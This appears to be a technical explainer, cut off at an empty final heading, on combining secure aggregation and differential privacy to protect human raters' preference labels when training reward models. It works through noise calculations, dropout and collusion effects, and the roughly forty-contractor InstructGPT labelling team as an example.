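# Differentially private secure aggregation of human preference labels: how many raters a reward model needs

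## Preference labels, encrypted sums and privacy noise

Differentially private secure aggregation lets an organisation learn a group's overall preferences while learning very little about any one member. It combines two techniques. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets a server see the sum of many contributions but not the individual ones. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee, achieved by adding random noise, that the published result would look nearly the same if any one contributor had not taken part. In AI training, the contributors are raters, who compare pairs of AI answers, and their comparisons are used to train a reward model, a program that scores answers roughly as the raters would.

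The privacy guarantee determines how much noise is added to the sum, regardless of the number of raters. The signal grows with each rater, so the noise matters little in a large pool, but the sum from a small pool may be mostly noise. The number of raters needed depends on how strong the guarantee is and exactly what it covers. There is no known test of the complete method on a real pool of raters. Researchers have measured its parts, so estimates for the whole method rely partly on calculation.

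### From a label to a reward model

Developers ask raters to compare answers because comparing is easier than writing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, illustrates the task with a question from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many language models. The question was who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that political positions change, and the person preferred the second answer. The record has a prompt, two answers and a preference label, which is a single bit marking the winner.

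A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for a small component that outputs one number, the score r. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to labels:

P(rater prefers A to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a 50% chance. If A leads by 1 the chance is 73%, and if it leads by 2 it is 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. A textbook with the same title as the survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), derives the resulting loss, the penalty that training tries to shrink:

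loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores the chosen answer 2 points below.

To lower the loss, the training program computes its gradient, the list of small parameter changes that would raise the loss fastest, and steps the other way. The simplest reward model makes the score a weighted sum of an answer's features, with weights θ. Let x be the features of the first answer minus those of the second, and let y be 1 if the rater preferred the first and 0 otherwise. As Liu and colleagues point out, the problem is then ordinary logistic regression, and one label contributes the gradient

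(σ(θ·x) − y) · x.

The bracket is the model's error in predicting that label. The gradient for the whole dataset is the sum of these terms, so a developer can add up each rater's terms first and then add the raters' totals. The same holds for a deep network, with a more complicated x. A server needs only the final sum to take the training step.

A single term, on the other hand, reveals its label, so a rater who sends in an unprotected gradient in effect discloses it. Flipping y changes the term by exactly x, which anyone with the two answers and the current model can compute. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalent for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. Flipping a label in DPO shifts the gradient along one line, which the text alone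 determines.

### What the encrypted sum hides

The same problem arose earlier with phone keyboards. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) wanted to train a next-word predictor on text messages without the messages leaving people's phones. Each phone would send only a gradient. But common networks have a parameter for each word in the vocabulary, and its gradient is non-zero only if the user typed that word, so the gradient reveals which words the user recently typed. Their protocol adds random masks to each phone's gradient, and the masks cancel when the gradients are summed. The server then learns that one or more people typed a word, but not who.

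The protocol guarantees that the server learns only what it can infer from the sum, but that can be a lot. If ten raters compare a pair of answers, voting 1 for the first or 0 for the second, and the server decrypts a total of 10, it knows all ten votes even though the encryption worked perfectly. A total of 9 is little better, because the lone dissenter can tell how everyone else voted.

Two totals that look harmless separately can also reveal a rater's vote when compared. Suppose ten raters vote and the total for the first answer is 6. One rater leaves, the server repeats the sum over the other nine, and the total is 5, so the rater who left voted for the first answer. This can happen without an attacker, because phones lose their connection, contractors quit, and training a model takes a long series of sums over changing groups of raters.

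The finished model is also built from the sums, and secure aggregation doesn't limit what it may reveal to people who never had access to the server.

### What a model can give away

The label is often the only private part of a record. Jiang and colleagues note that in OpenAI's summarisation data, the prompts are public Reddit posts and a model wrote the summaries, so only the choice between summaries belongs to the rater. A choice on a political or ethical question can reveal the rater's beliefs or group membership, which can lead to harassment or discrimination at work. In the Meta study *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2026) add that models are especially prone to memorise labels, because labels affect the loss more directly than anything else in the record. Developers also cannot leave labels out of training the way they can leave out a sensitive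 feature.

One choice between two summaries of a Reddit post reveals very little about the rater, but many small choices together may reveal more. *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (2025) cites a study of 58,000 Facebook users whose Likes predicted gender with an AUC of 0.93 and smoking with an AUC of 0.73. (AUC is the chance that the predictor ranks a random person with the trait above a random person without it; 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.) Facebook users choose what to Like, whereas raters judge the pairs they are given, so a label probably reveals less about a person than a Like does, though a working rater may produce hundreds of labels.

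To test whether preference data leaks from a trained model, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025) ran membership inference attacks, in which an attacker holds a record and tries to tell whether the developer trained on it. Their study, *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, first circulated in 2024, and later work builds on it. The attack compares the trained model with a reference model, normally the version from just before preference training. It computes how much more probable training has made each answer, then subtracts the figure for the rejected answer from the figure for the chosen one. A large difference suggests that the model was trained on the pair.

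They attacked models from the GPT-2, OpenLLaMA, Mistral and Gemma families after training on two datasets. With Mistral-7B and questions from Stack Exchange, the attack on whole pairs reached an AUC of 0.93 against DPO. Against PPO, an older method that trains a reward model and then tunes the language model to score well on it, the AUC was 0.52, barely better than chance. The other dataset, IMDB film reviews, posed an easier task, which Mistral-7B had nearly mastered after a fifth of one pass through the data. On that task, the AUC was only 0.56 even against DPO.

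The 0.93 depends on the generous assumption that the attacker has the reference model, which is realistic for open models but much less so for closed ones. A substitute of a different size from the same family worked almost as well in the tests, at 0.88 for a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA. The data also differed from a rater's daily work, because site votes ranked the Stack Exchange answers and positive sentiment decided the IMDB pairs. The 0.52 applies only to the language model at the end of the PPO pipeline. The attack did not target the reward model, which was trained directly on the labels, so the figure is not evidence that a developer can safely publish one.

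Other work also suggests that training a model directly on preference data can expose that data. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) found that a code model seldom reproduced examples used only to train its reward model, and that learning directly from preferences made reproduction more likely. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that open models readily repeat material from their later training stages. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (Yang, Liu and Li, August 2026) adapted the 2024 attack to HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons, and got an AUC of 0.80 against a small Gemma model after 100 steps of DPO. Each attack set held at most 100 training pairs and an equal number of pairs not used in training, and the experiment used only three random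 seeds, so the second decimal is unreliable.

All of these attacks test whether a record or its text was in the training data. A rater may care more about whether someone who already has the prompt and both answers can work out which one the rater chose. Jiang and colleagues tested that. A good model predicts human choices even on pairs it has never seen, so they subtracted this general accuracy and counted only the attacker's extra accuracy on the training pairs. For ordinary DPO, the extra was 9.8 percentage points on HH-RLHF, 7.4 on the summarisation data and 9.6 on a third dataset, UltraFeedback. This is far from revealing everyone's labels, but it is clearly above zero, and encryption on the way to the server would not have changed it.

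### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the leak at its source, by making the output itself uncertain. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes it as a technology that quantifies the risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset. The quantities are ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit of data, and for any set O of possible outputs,

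Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

Smaller values of ε give more protection. When δ is zero, seeing the output can multiply an observer's odds by at most e^ε, as Jiang and colleagues show for preference labels. An observer who starts at 50:50 about a rater's choice can become at most 62% certain at ε = 0.5, or 73% at ε = 1. At ε = 5 the limit is above 99%, which gives that rater little protection. The δ term allows for rare outputs that exceed the e^ε limit, and developers keep δ well below one divided by the number of units in the data.

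How much noise this takes depends on the **sensitivity** of the sum, the furthest that one unit of data can move it. For a count of votes worth 0 or 1, the sensitivity is 1. The usual recipe for sums, the **Gaussian mechanism**, adds a draw from a bell curve with mean zero to every coordinate of the sum:

released value = true sum + N(0, s²), with s = z × sensitivity.

Here z is the noise multiplier, which grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε and only slowly as δ shrinks. The formula does not include the number of raters, so noise with a standard deviation of 5 would obscure the result of a vote among ten raters but hardly affect one among ten thousand.

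With noise added, a published total of 10.8 or 7.3 in the earlier examples no longer proves that the vote was unanimous. Subtracting one noisy total from another gives the missing rater's vote plus the noise from both totals. No later computation on the noisy sums can weaken this protection, so a reward model trained only on them carries the same privacy guarantee, which encryption could not provide.

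Gradients have no preset maximum size, so they need one more step, called **clipping**. If a contribution g is longer than a chosen limit C, the program shrinks it to length C and keeps its direction. The sensitivity is then C. Lowering C reduces the noise but further shrinks the contributions the model had most to learn from.

Definitions also vary in what "differ in one unit" means. Some papers define it as adding or removing a unit, and others as replacing one, which can double the sensitivity. For votes worth 0 or 1, the sensitivity is 1 under either definition, but for votes worth −1 or +1, removing a vote changes the sum by 1 and flipping it changes the sum by 2.

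Every release causes some privacy loss, and the rule for adding up the losses is called **composition**. In its basic form the ε values add, so two releases about the same data at ε = 1 give a total of 2. With Gaussian noise, finer accounting shows that the total over many releases grows roughly with the square root of their number. Developers usually train reward models with one pass over the data to avoid overfitting. If each label enters exactly one batch, only one release uses it and its privacy loss does not accumulate.

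That argument holds for a single label but not for a rater whose fifty labels are scattered over fifty batches, so the **privacy unit**, the thing that D has and D′ lacks, matters as much as ε does. The unit may be one label, with the prompt and answers treated as public, one whole record, including its text, or everything that one rater contributed, which gives rater-level privacy (papers call it user-level privacy). A guarantee of ε = 1 per label weakens to ε = 50 for a rater with fifty labels, which gives no meaningful protection to anything that shows in all fifty, such as the rater's politics. Rater-level privacy covers that case but leaves far fewer units. A dataset of 100,000 labels from forty raters has 100,000 units when the unit is a label, but only forty when it is a rater.

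Protecting only the labels rather than whole records makes a large practical difference. Jiang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 161,000 comparisons. When they protected whole records with clipping and Gaussian noise, at a very weak ε of 16, the model ranked 55% of test pairs as the humans had, compared with 64% without privacy. Their own method, which protects only the label, reached 63.6% at ε = 1. The two runs also use different mechanisms, but this difference follows from what each protects. When the text is public, it is enough to randomise the gradient along the single line on which a flipped label can move it. They leave protection for all of a rater's labels taken together to future work.

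### Whom the rater has to trust

The noise can enter at three points, and each asks the rater to trust somebody different.

| Noise | Who adds it | What the server sees | Whom the rater must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The server | Every label, or the exact sum if raters also use secure aggregation | The server, to add the noise and keep the exact figures to itself |
| Distributed | Each rater's device, a small share | The noisy sum | The encryption, and enough other devices to add their shares |
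| Local | Each rater's device, the full amount | Each noisy label | Only the rater's own device |

Distributed noise combines secure aggregation with differential privacy. If each of n raters adds independent Gaussian noise with variance s²/n, the total noise has variance s², the same as a trusted server would have added. Each rater's share is too small to protect them on its own. With forty raters, its standard deviation is about 16% of the total's, so it would not hide a rater's labels from a server that saw contributions individually, and privacy depends on the encryption holding. The protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues still works when up to a third of participants drop out, but the sum would then carry only two thirds of the planned variance, so a careful designer increases the variance of each share by half. Raters must still place some trust in the server. In the version for phones,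 the server passes on everyone's encryption keys, and a dishonest one could swap them during that first exchange.

Local noise avoids all this. For a label the standard form is **randomised response**, which Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, apply to reward models. Before a label leaves the rater's device, the device flips it with probability

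1 / (1 + e^ε)

and otherwise sends it unchanged. A true label is then e^ε times as likely to arrive as its opposite, which is exactly what the definition permits, with δ at zero. At ε = 3 the device flips about 5% of labels, at ε = 1 about 27%, and at ε = 0.5 about 38%. The developer knows the flip rate and can correct for it on average: with flip probability q, a true share p of votes for the first answer shows up as q + (1 − 2q)p, which one can solve for p. The correction cannot bring back the information lost in the flips, so local noise needs many more labels than central noise for the same accuracy.

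In exchange, the rater gets protection that no server can remove. When Jiang and colleagues trained on labels flipped at the ε = 0.5 rate, their attacker's extra accuracy in guessing HH-RLHF labels fell from 9.8 percentage points to 0.2.

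## A vote on one pair of answers

Suppose a developer asks n raters which of two answers, A or B, they prefer. A vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B counts as 0. The server should be able to recover only a noisy total, with enough noise to hide any single vote. Each rater votes once, so a privacy guarantee for one label covers that rater's entire contribution. Training a reward model requires sums of gradients instead of votes, but the server adds them in the same way.

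### Masks that cancel

In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, every pair of raters shares a random number. One adds it to their vote and the other subtracts it, so it cancels out in the total. The arithmetic is modulo m, so totals wrap round at m as hours do at twelve. A masked vote is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m − 1, so the server can learn nothing about the original vote from the masked vote alone.

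In an example with three raters and m = 100, raters 1 and 2 share the number 37, raters 1 and 3 share 82, and raters 2 and 3 share 15.

| Rater | Vote | Masks | Result | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +37 +82 | 120 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | −37 +15 | −22 | 78 |
| 3 | 1 | −82 −15 | −96 | 4 |

The server adds 20, 78 and 4 to get 102, which wraps round to 2, the number of votes for A.

Each pair of raters' devices computes its masks from a shared secret, without sending the masks to each other. Each device publishes a key through the server, and every pair uses the published keys to derive a secret that only those two know (a Diffie-Hellman key exchange). A pseudorandom generator expands the secret into as many masks as the pair needs, one for a single vote or a million for a gradient with a million entries. By the paper's cost formula, each of forty devices transfers about 9 kilobytes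 to deliver a one-bit vote. The relative overhead is much smaller for large inputs. With 1,024 users who each send about a million 16-bit numbers, traffic is 1.73 times what it would be without encryption.

### When a rater disappears

If rater 3's phone fails before it sends anything, the server gets 20 + 78 = 98, although the two remaining votes add up to 1. The extra 97 is the sum of the masks 82 and 15, which only rater 3's message would have cancelled.

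To handle dropouts, each device splits the key used to generate its masks into n pieces before the vote and gives one to each rater. Any t pieces are enough to recover the key, but fewer than t reveal nothing about it. When a rater drops out, the server collects t pieces from the remaining raters, rebuilds the missing rater's masks and removes them from the total.

If rater 3's message is only late, this repair could expose the vote, because the server could remove the rebuilt masks when the message arrives. Each rater therefore adds a private mask, which no other rater shares, and distributes pieces of it too. At the end, the server must declare each rater present or gone. The survivors release pieces of the private mask for a rater who is present, and pieces of the key for one who is gone. An honest device never releases both for the same rater, so the private mask still hides a late vote.

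The right value of t depends on how much the raters trust the server. Bonawitz and colleagues require more than half the raters if the server follows the protocol but tries to learn individual votes from the messages it receives. They require two thirds if the server might misreport who dropped out, and four fifths if it can also read the memory of some raters' devices. In a pool of forty, at least 21, 27 or 32 raters must therefore stay to the end for the protocol to produce a result.

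### Noise in whole numbers

The masks hide individual votes but leave the total exact, so the raters also have to add noise. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, derived the exact amount. For a count that one rater can change by at most 1, Gaussian noise with standard deviation s is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if

Φ(1/(2s) − εs) − e^ε · Φ(−1/(2s) − εs) ≤ δ,

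where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. A computer finds the smallest s that satisfies this by trial and error. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the answer is about 3.73 votes. With ε = 8, it is about 0.60 votes. The older textbook formula, √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, gives 4.84 votes at ε = 1, nearly a third more noise than the guarantee requires.

Each of the n raters adds a share of this noise, with variance s²/n. But Gaussian noise takes fractional values, and the masks work only on whole numbers. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, solved this with the discrete Gaussian, a bell curve restricted to whole numbers. It gives each whole number x a probability proportional to

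e^(−x² / (2σ²)).

Two ordinary Gaussian draws add up to another Gaussian, but two discrete Gaussian draws add up only approximately to another discrete Gaussian. Kairouz and colleagues proved a bound on the difference that holds when each share has a standard deviation of at least ½ and tightens exponentially as the shares' variance grows. For two shares with variance 3, the probability of any total differs from that under a true discrete Gaussian by less than one part in a trillion.

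For forty raters at ε = 1, each share has a standard deviation of 3.73/√40, or 0.59 votes. This only just meets the requirement, and the bound still gives a privacy loss about five times that of true Gaussian noise. Counting in tenths of a vote makes the correction too small to matter. A vote for A becomes 10, each noise share gets a standard deviation of 5.9, and the server divides the total by 10 at the end. Sedimo, Lashua and colleagues (2025) do the same with a factor of 1,000 in *Distributed HDMM*, a system for private statistics such as census counts. They calculate that even a factor of 100 would add less than 10⁻⁸⁵ to the privacy loss with 5,000 participants.

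Each of the forty raters then sends

(10 × vote + noise share + private mask + shared masks) mod m.

The modulus m must be large enough to hold the sum of the votes plus the noise. The scaled votes add up to at most 400 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 37, so m = 2,048 is ample if the server reads the top half of the range as negative numbers. If m were too small, a total showing a large majority for A could wrap around and look like a large majority for B.

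### How close it comes to a trusted server

Kairouz and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of the sum is at most of the order of

c²d / ε²,

where c is the clipping limit and d is the number of coordinates. (Their ε belongs to concentrated differential privacy, a variant that makes it easier to track the total loss over many releases.) The number of raters does not appear, and apart from a constant factor this is the error a trusted server would cause by adding the noise itself. In a vote on one pair, c and d are both 1, so the typical error is of the order of 1/ε votes whether ten people vote or ten thousand. The result assumes a large enough modulus, which has to grow at least in proportion to the number of participants.

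They first tested the mechanism on averages of random vectors, where it nearly matched ordinary Gaussian noise with 16 bits per coordinate. They then trained models on handwriting from 3,400 writers and on posts by 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow. Most rounds included 60 to 100 people, and a larger test included 1,000. The mechanism also matched central noise in these tests once each number had enough bits. With too few bits, rounding and wrap-around reduced accuracy, and some tag-prediction runs at 12 bits failed to converge.

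These experiments show that distributed noise can be as accurate as central noise, but not that either is accurate enough for a small pool of raters. Even the rounds with 60 people were part of training runs of 1,500 rounds that drew on hundreds of thousands of users. The reported ε values assume that an attacker does not know who took part in each round. The paper acknowledges that this assumption fails for the server, which contacts the participants, so the guarantee against the server is weaker than those values indicate.

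Later work has mostly reduced the method's traffic and computing time. *Efficient Differentially Private Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Stevens, Skalka and colleagues, 2021) uses encryption that relies on small random errors, and the errors left in the decrypted sum also serve as the privacy noise. For 500 participants with 20,000 numbers each, this reduced traffic from about 2 times the unencrypted amount to 1.7 times, and the server's computing time from minutes to seconds. *DisAgg* (2026) reports at least a threefold speed-up over OPA, another recent protocol, with 10,000 participants, some of whom drop out or collude.

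Other researchers replaced the noise, moving from binomial noise to the discrete Gaussian and then to Skellam noise, the difference between two Poisson counts, as Heikkilä (2024) describes in *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning*. Skellam shares add up exactly to Skellam noise, which helps when the pool is so large that each rater's share is small. *SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026), a survey of methods that combine encryption with differential privacy, cites a case with 10,000 participants and shares of standard deviation 0.5 in which the privacy bound for the discrete Gaussian is a million times larger than the one for Skellam noise. The choice between the two hardly matters for forty raters who count in tenths of a vote.

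Secure aggregation is also fast enough at this scale. In simulations by Sedimo and colleagues, privately releasing thousands of census counts took 2.8 seconds with 100 participants and 8.3 seconds with 3,000. Protecting against participants and servers that break the rules raised the time for 3,000 participants to 41.8 seconds. None of these improvements reduces the noise below what a trusted server would add, so the required number of raters stays the same.

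### The break-even number

A vote would be uncertain even without privacy noise, because the raters are a sample. If a share p of the wider population prefers A, the number of votes for A among n randomly chosen raters has variance n·p(1 − p). This is largest in an evenly split population, where it is n/4 and the standard deviation is √n/2. Privacy noise adds variance s². The **break-even number of raters** is the pool size at which the two are equal:

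n/4 = s², so n = 4s².

At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this gives 4 × 3.73², or about 56 raters. At ε = 8 it gives 1.4, so the noise is smaller than the sampling error in any pool of two or more raters.

Nothing sudden happens at 56. The variance there is twice what it would be without noise, and the pool is as informative as 28 raters whose votes the server could count exactly. More generally, n raters with noise are worth

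n² / (n + 4s²)

raters without it. At ε = 1, forty raters are worth about 17 and four hundred are worth about 351. The loss never quite disappears, but in large pools it levels off at about 56 raters.

The number of raters needed grows in proportion to the number of pairs each rater votes on. Suppose every rater votes on the same k pairs and the guarantee covers all of a rater's votes together. One rater can then change each of the k counts by 1, and the length of that change as a vector is √k. Gaussian noise must scale with this length, so each count needs noise of 3.73√k votes and the break-even number of raters becomes about 56 times k. Ten pairs need about 560 raters. With forty raters and ten pairs, each count would include at most forty votes and have noise of nearly 12 votes.

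The figure of 56 assumes Gaussian noise, which is not the best choice for a single count. Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, satisfies ε = 1 and δ = 0 with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, votes. This lowers the break-even number to 8. Capano and colleagues describe how participants can build Laplace noise from small shares, as they can with Gaussian noise. But the scale of Laplace noise depends on the sum of a rater's changes, which is k, so its break-even number is 8k². That is lower than 56k for up to six pairs and higher from seven on. Training a reward model involves far more than seven numbers, so Gaussian noise and the figure of 56 are the better guide to it.

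### Forty raters and a 60/40 split

Suppose 60% of the population prefers A and the developer draws forty raters at random. The expected result is 24 votes to 16. B wins outright in 7.4% of such pools and ties in another 5.5%. If a coin flip decides ties, the wrong answer wins 10.2% of the time before anyone adds noise.

With distributed Gaussian noise at ε = 1, the published total for a pool with exactly 24 votes for A would fall between about 17 and 31 in 95% of runs. Averaged over all the pools the developer might draw, the wrong answer wins 20.5% of the time. With randomised response, each device flips its vote with probability 27%, which lowers the expected share for A from 60% to 54.6%. The wrong answer then wins 28% of the time. The table compares these figures with those for a larger pool and a weaker guarantee. Its last column gives the results if each device adds the full Gaussian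 noise to its own vote.

| Raters | ε | No noise | Distributed Gaussian | Randomised response | Local Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 10.2% | 20.5% | 28.0% | 43.3% |
| 400 | 1 | 0.003% | 0.008% | 3.2% | 30% |
| 40 | 8 | 10.2% | 10.4% | 10.2% | 21% |
| 400 | 8 | 0.003% | 0.003% | 0.003% | 0.5% |

These are the calculated chances of picking the wrong answer, assuming everyone votes honestly and stays to the end. The Gaussian columns use δ = 0.00001.

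With forty raters and ε = 1, the noise added for privacy doubles the 10% chance of a mistake. The developer could bring it back to 10% by recruiting 32 more raters, for a total of 72. With four hundred raters, the same noise nearly triples the chance of a mistake, but the chance stays below one in ten thousand. At ε = 8, the noise makes almost no difference for either pool, but raters get only a very weak privacy guarantee.

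Sometimes the forty raters are the whole population of interest, as when a company polls its own panel of experts. The vote then has no sampling error, so a 24 to 16 majority would always win an exact count. With distributed noise at ε = 1, the minority would win 14% of the time. The break-even number does not apply to this case, because noise is the only source of error.

### What the encryption gains

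The results in the last column of the table are poor because independent noise accumulates. If each of n devices adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to its own vote, the variances add up to ns², so the noise in the total has standard deviation s√n. With distributed noise, the standard deviation is only s. Encryption therefore reduces the noise by a factor of √n compared with local Gaussian noise, which is 6.3 for forty raters, 20 for four hundred and 1,000 for a million.

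Capano and colleagues make the same comparison for counts in general. The error grows with √n under local noise and stays constant under central noise. They mention a Google system with local noise that failed to detect a signal common to a million users, despite billions of reports. In a simulation with 1,000 participants, Sedimo and colleagues found that the error was roughly ten times as large with local noise as with their distributed version.

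The gain is smallest in a small pool, where the developer needs it most. It can be negative, because randomised response is much more efficient than local Gaussian noise when there are only two possible answers. At ε = 1, randomised response adds noise of about 0.96√n votes to the total after correction for the flips. For pools of up to 15 raters, that is less than the 3.73 votes added by distributed Gaussian noise, so the developer would do better to use randomised response without encryption. At ε = 8, randomised response adds less noise for pools of up to roughly 1,100 raters, which is why it does slightly better for forty raters in the table. Distributed Laplace noise removes most of this disadvantage at ε = 1, beating randomised response in pools of three or more raters.

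No version of the protocol can beat a trusted server that uses the same kind of noise, because the raters' shares add up to s at best.

### When ten of the forty leave or collude

If each of the forty raters prepares a noise share with variance s²/40 and ten then lose their connection, the remaining thirty shares reduce the noise from 3.73 to 3.23 votes. By Balle and Wang's condition, the guarantee at the same δ weakens from ε = 1 to about 1.17. Kairouz and colleagues also found that privacy declines gradually as participants drop out. They point out that the server can add the missing noise before it publishes the result. That protects raters from outsiders but not from the server, which has already seen the less noisy total.

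Ten raters who collude with the server have the same effect on the noise. They tell the server their votes and noise shares, and the server subtracts both, leaving the other thirty raters' total with thirty shares of noise. Those thirty raters again have ε ≈ 1.17. The masks still hide their individual votes, because ten colluders have only ten pieces of anyone's key and the server needs at least 21. If ten raters drop out and another ten collude, only twenty shares protect the rest, and ε rises to about 1.47.

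The designer can allow for these losses in advance. If up to t raters may collude and up to s_d may drop out, Capano and colleagues set the variance of each share to at least

s² / (n − t − s_d).

Even when no group colludes, Heikkilä notes, any participant can subtract their own noise, so the other n − 1 shares should be enough by themselves. With forty raters that adds barely 1% to the standard deviation. Larger allowances cost more, and the pool pays for them even when everyone turns out to be honest:

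| Raters the design can lose | Noise if all forty take part honestly | Wrong answer wins | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.73 votes | 20.5% | 56 |
| 10 | 4.31 votes | 22.5% | 74 |
| 20 | 5.27 votes | 25.7% | 111 |
| 39 | 23.6 votes | 43.3% | none |

The break-even numbers for 10 and 20 assume that the design allows for the same fraction of a larger pool, a quarter or a half. In the last row, each rater trusts nobody else and adds the full noise. This is the same as local Gaussian noise, so the encryption provides no benefit. The noise then grows as fast as the sampling error, so no pool is large enough to make them equal. Capano and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained image classifiers with 100 participants per round. Protecting against collusion by all but one participant lowered accuracy by up to 70 percentage points.

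Dropouts also reduce the number of votes. If the design allows for ten dropouts and ten raters do leave, the remaining thirty have the full guarantee of ε = 1, but the wrong answer wins about 26% of the time. The strictest of Bonawitz and colleagues' thresholds requires 32 remaining raters, so under it there would be no result.

Two methods can stop colluders from subtracting their noise. In the first, each rater receives several encrypted noise values from others and picks one without learning its value. In the second, several servers jointly generate a single noise value under encryption, so nobody knows it. Capano and colleagues measured the second method at about 19 seconds with three servers over a wide-area network, which is too slow to repeat in every round of training but acceptable for a single vote. The second method also brings the noise back to 3.73 votes however many raters collude,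 provided that the servers do not.

A dishonest rater can also attack the result. In a count by tenths, a vote for A should be 10, but a rater could submit 400 and the masks would hide it. Sedimo and colleagues note that their system can work with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a device prove that its input is in the permitted range without revealing the input. Raters can also cheat by adding no noise. Stevens and colleagues assume that at least half the participants are honest and accept the weaker guarantee that follows if the rest add none. For forty raters at ε = 1, twenty raters adding no noise is again equivalent to twenty missing shares, which leaves the honest raters with ε ≈ 1.47.

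## Forty contractors: the InstructGPT labelling team

About forty contractors produced the human data behind InstructGPT, a set of language models that OpenAI introduced in 2022, some months before ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the team in more detail than leading developers usually offer today, so the team makes a good historical test case. Forty people can hold a single vote with a privacy guarantee of ε = 1, though the noise doubles their chance of picking the wrong answer, and training a reward model requires much more from them than a single vote.

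### Who ranked what

OpenAI hired the contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a labelling company. Candidates first took a screening test that compared their rankings of answers with the researchers' rankings, and OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small so they could stay in close contact with it, and answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room.

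For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Each pair of answers gives one preference label, so a ranking yields between 6 and 36 labels. The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts, which gives between 200,000 and 1.2 million labels before OpenAI dropped the ties. If the contractors shared the work equally, each ranked the answers to about 830 training prompts and supplied 5,000 to 30,000 of these labels.

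About 7.7% of the training prompts, or about 64 per contractor, asked for opinionated content. The paper's acknowledgements thank the labellers by name, so their membership of the pool is public, and a privacy guarantee would have to hide what each of them preferred. Because each contractor produced thousands of labels, the guarantee would need to provide rater-level privacy.

### Pool sizes since 2022

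Leading developers now disclose little about their raters. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen AI companies on openness. On questions about how they acquire training data, the average score was 31%, with OpenAI at 8%, Anthropic at 25% and Google at 33%. One of those questions concerns the people who produce the data, but it covers their pay, location and labour protections, so a company could earn full marks without stating how many raters it has.

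In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, Casilli quotes a newspaper investigation of GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies raters to Google. Workers there said the company started with 25 "super raters" in 2023 and later had almost 2,000.

Published datasets give firmer numbers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset had more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Three to five of them judged each of the 40,476 samples, so the average rater supplied 19 to 32 of those labels. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, in which 227 raters supplied four labels for each of 10,461 pairs, or about 184 labels per person. At the other extreme, *Reward Lightning* (2026) describes a video reward model that relied on five professional annotators and 64,390 pairs of clips.

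### Why raters add up gradients instead of votes

A vote needs many raters to judge the same pair, which seldom happens in preference data. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, because of cost. *ResponseRank* treats one label per comparison as typical, and discards three of MultiPref's four labels to match. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* describes a similar choice between breadth and depth for test data, since a fixed budget buys either many items with few raters each or few items with many. A reward model has to score answers to prompts that nobody has labelled, which is a reason to choose breadth. But when a comparison has only one vote, noise of 3.73 votes would hide it.

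Gradients avoid this problem because they are all taken with respect to the same model parameters, so they can be added even if no two raters saw the same pair. In each round of training, the server would send the current reward model to all the raters' devices. Each device would compute the average gradient over its rater's labels, clip it to the limit C, add noise and masks as in the vote, and send the result to the server. The server would recover only the noisy sum, divide it by the number of raters and update the model.

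Clipping limits the norm of each rater's whole gradient to C, so a contractor with 30,000 labels has no more influence than one with fifty. The extra labels only make that contractor's gradient more reliable.

InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, every device would have to upload a 12-gigabyte gradient in each round. OpenAI made one pass through the data in batches of 64 prompts, or about 519 rounds, so each contractor would have uploaded about 6 terabytes. A practical version would freeze most of the model and train a small part of it. That part might be a linear reward model with 2,048 weights, one for each feature the language model computes, or an adapter, which inserts a million extra weights into the frozen model.

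### Noise against the clipping limit

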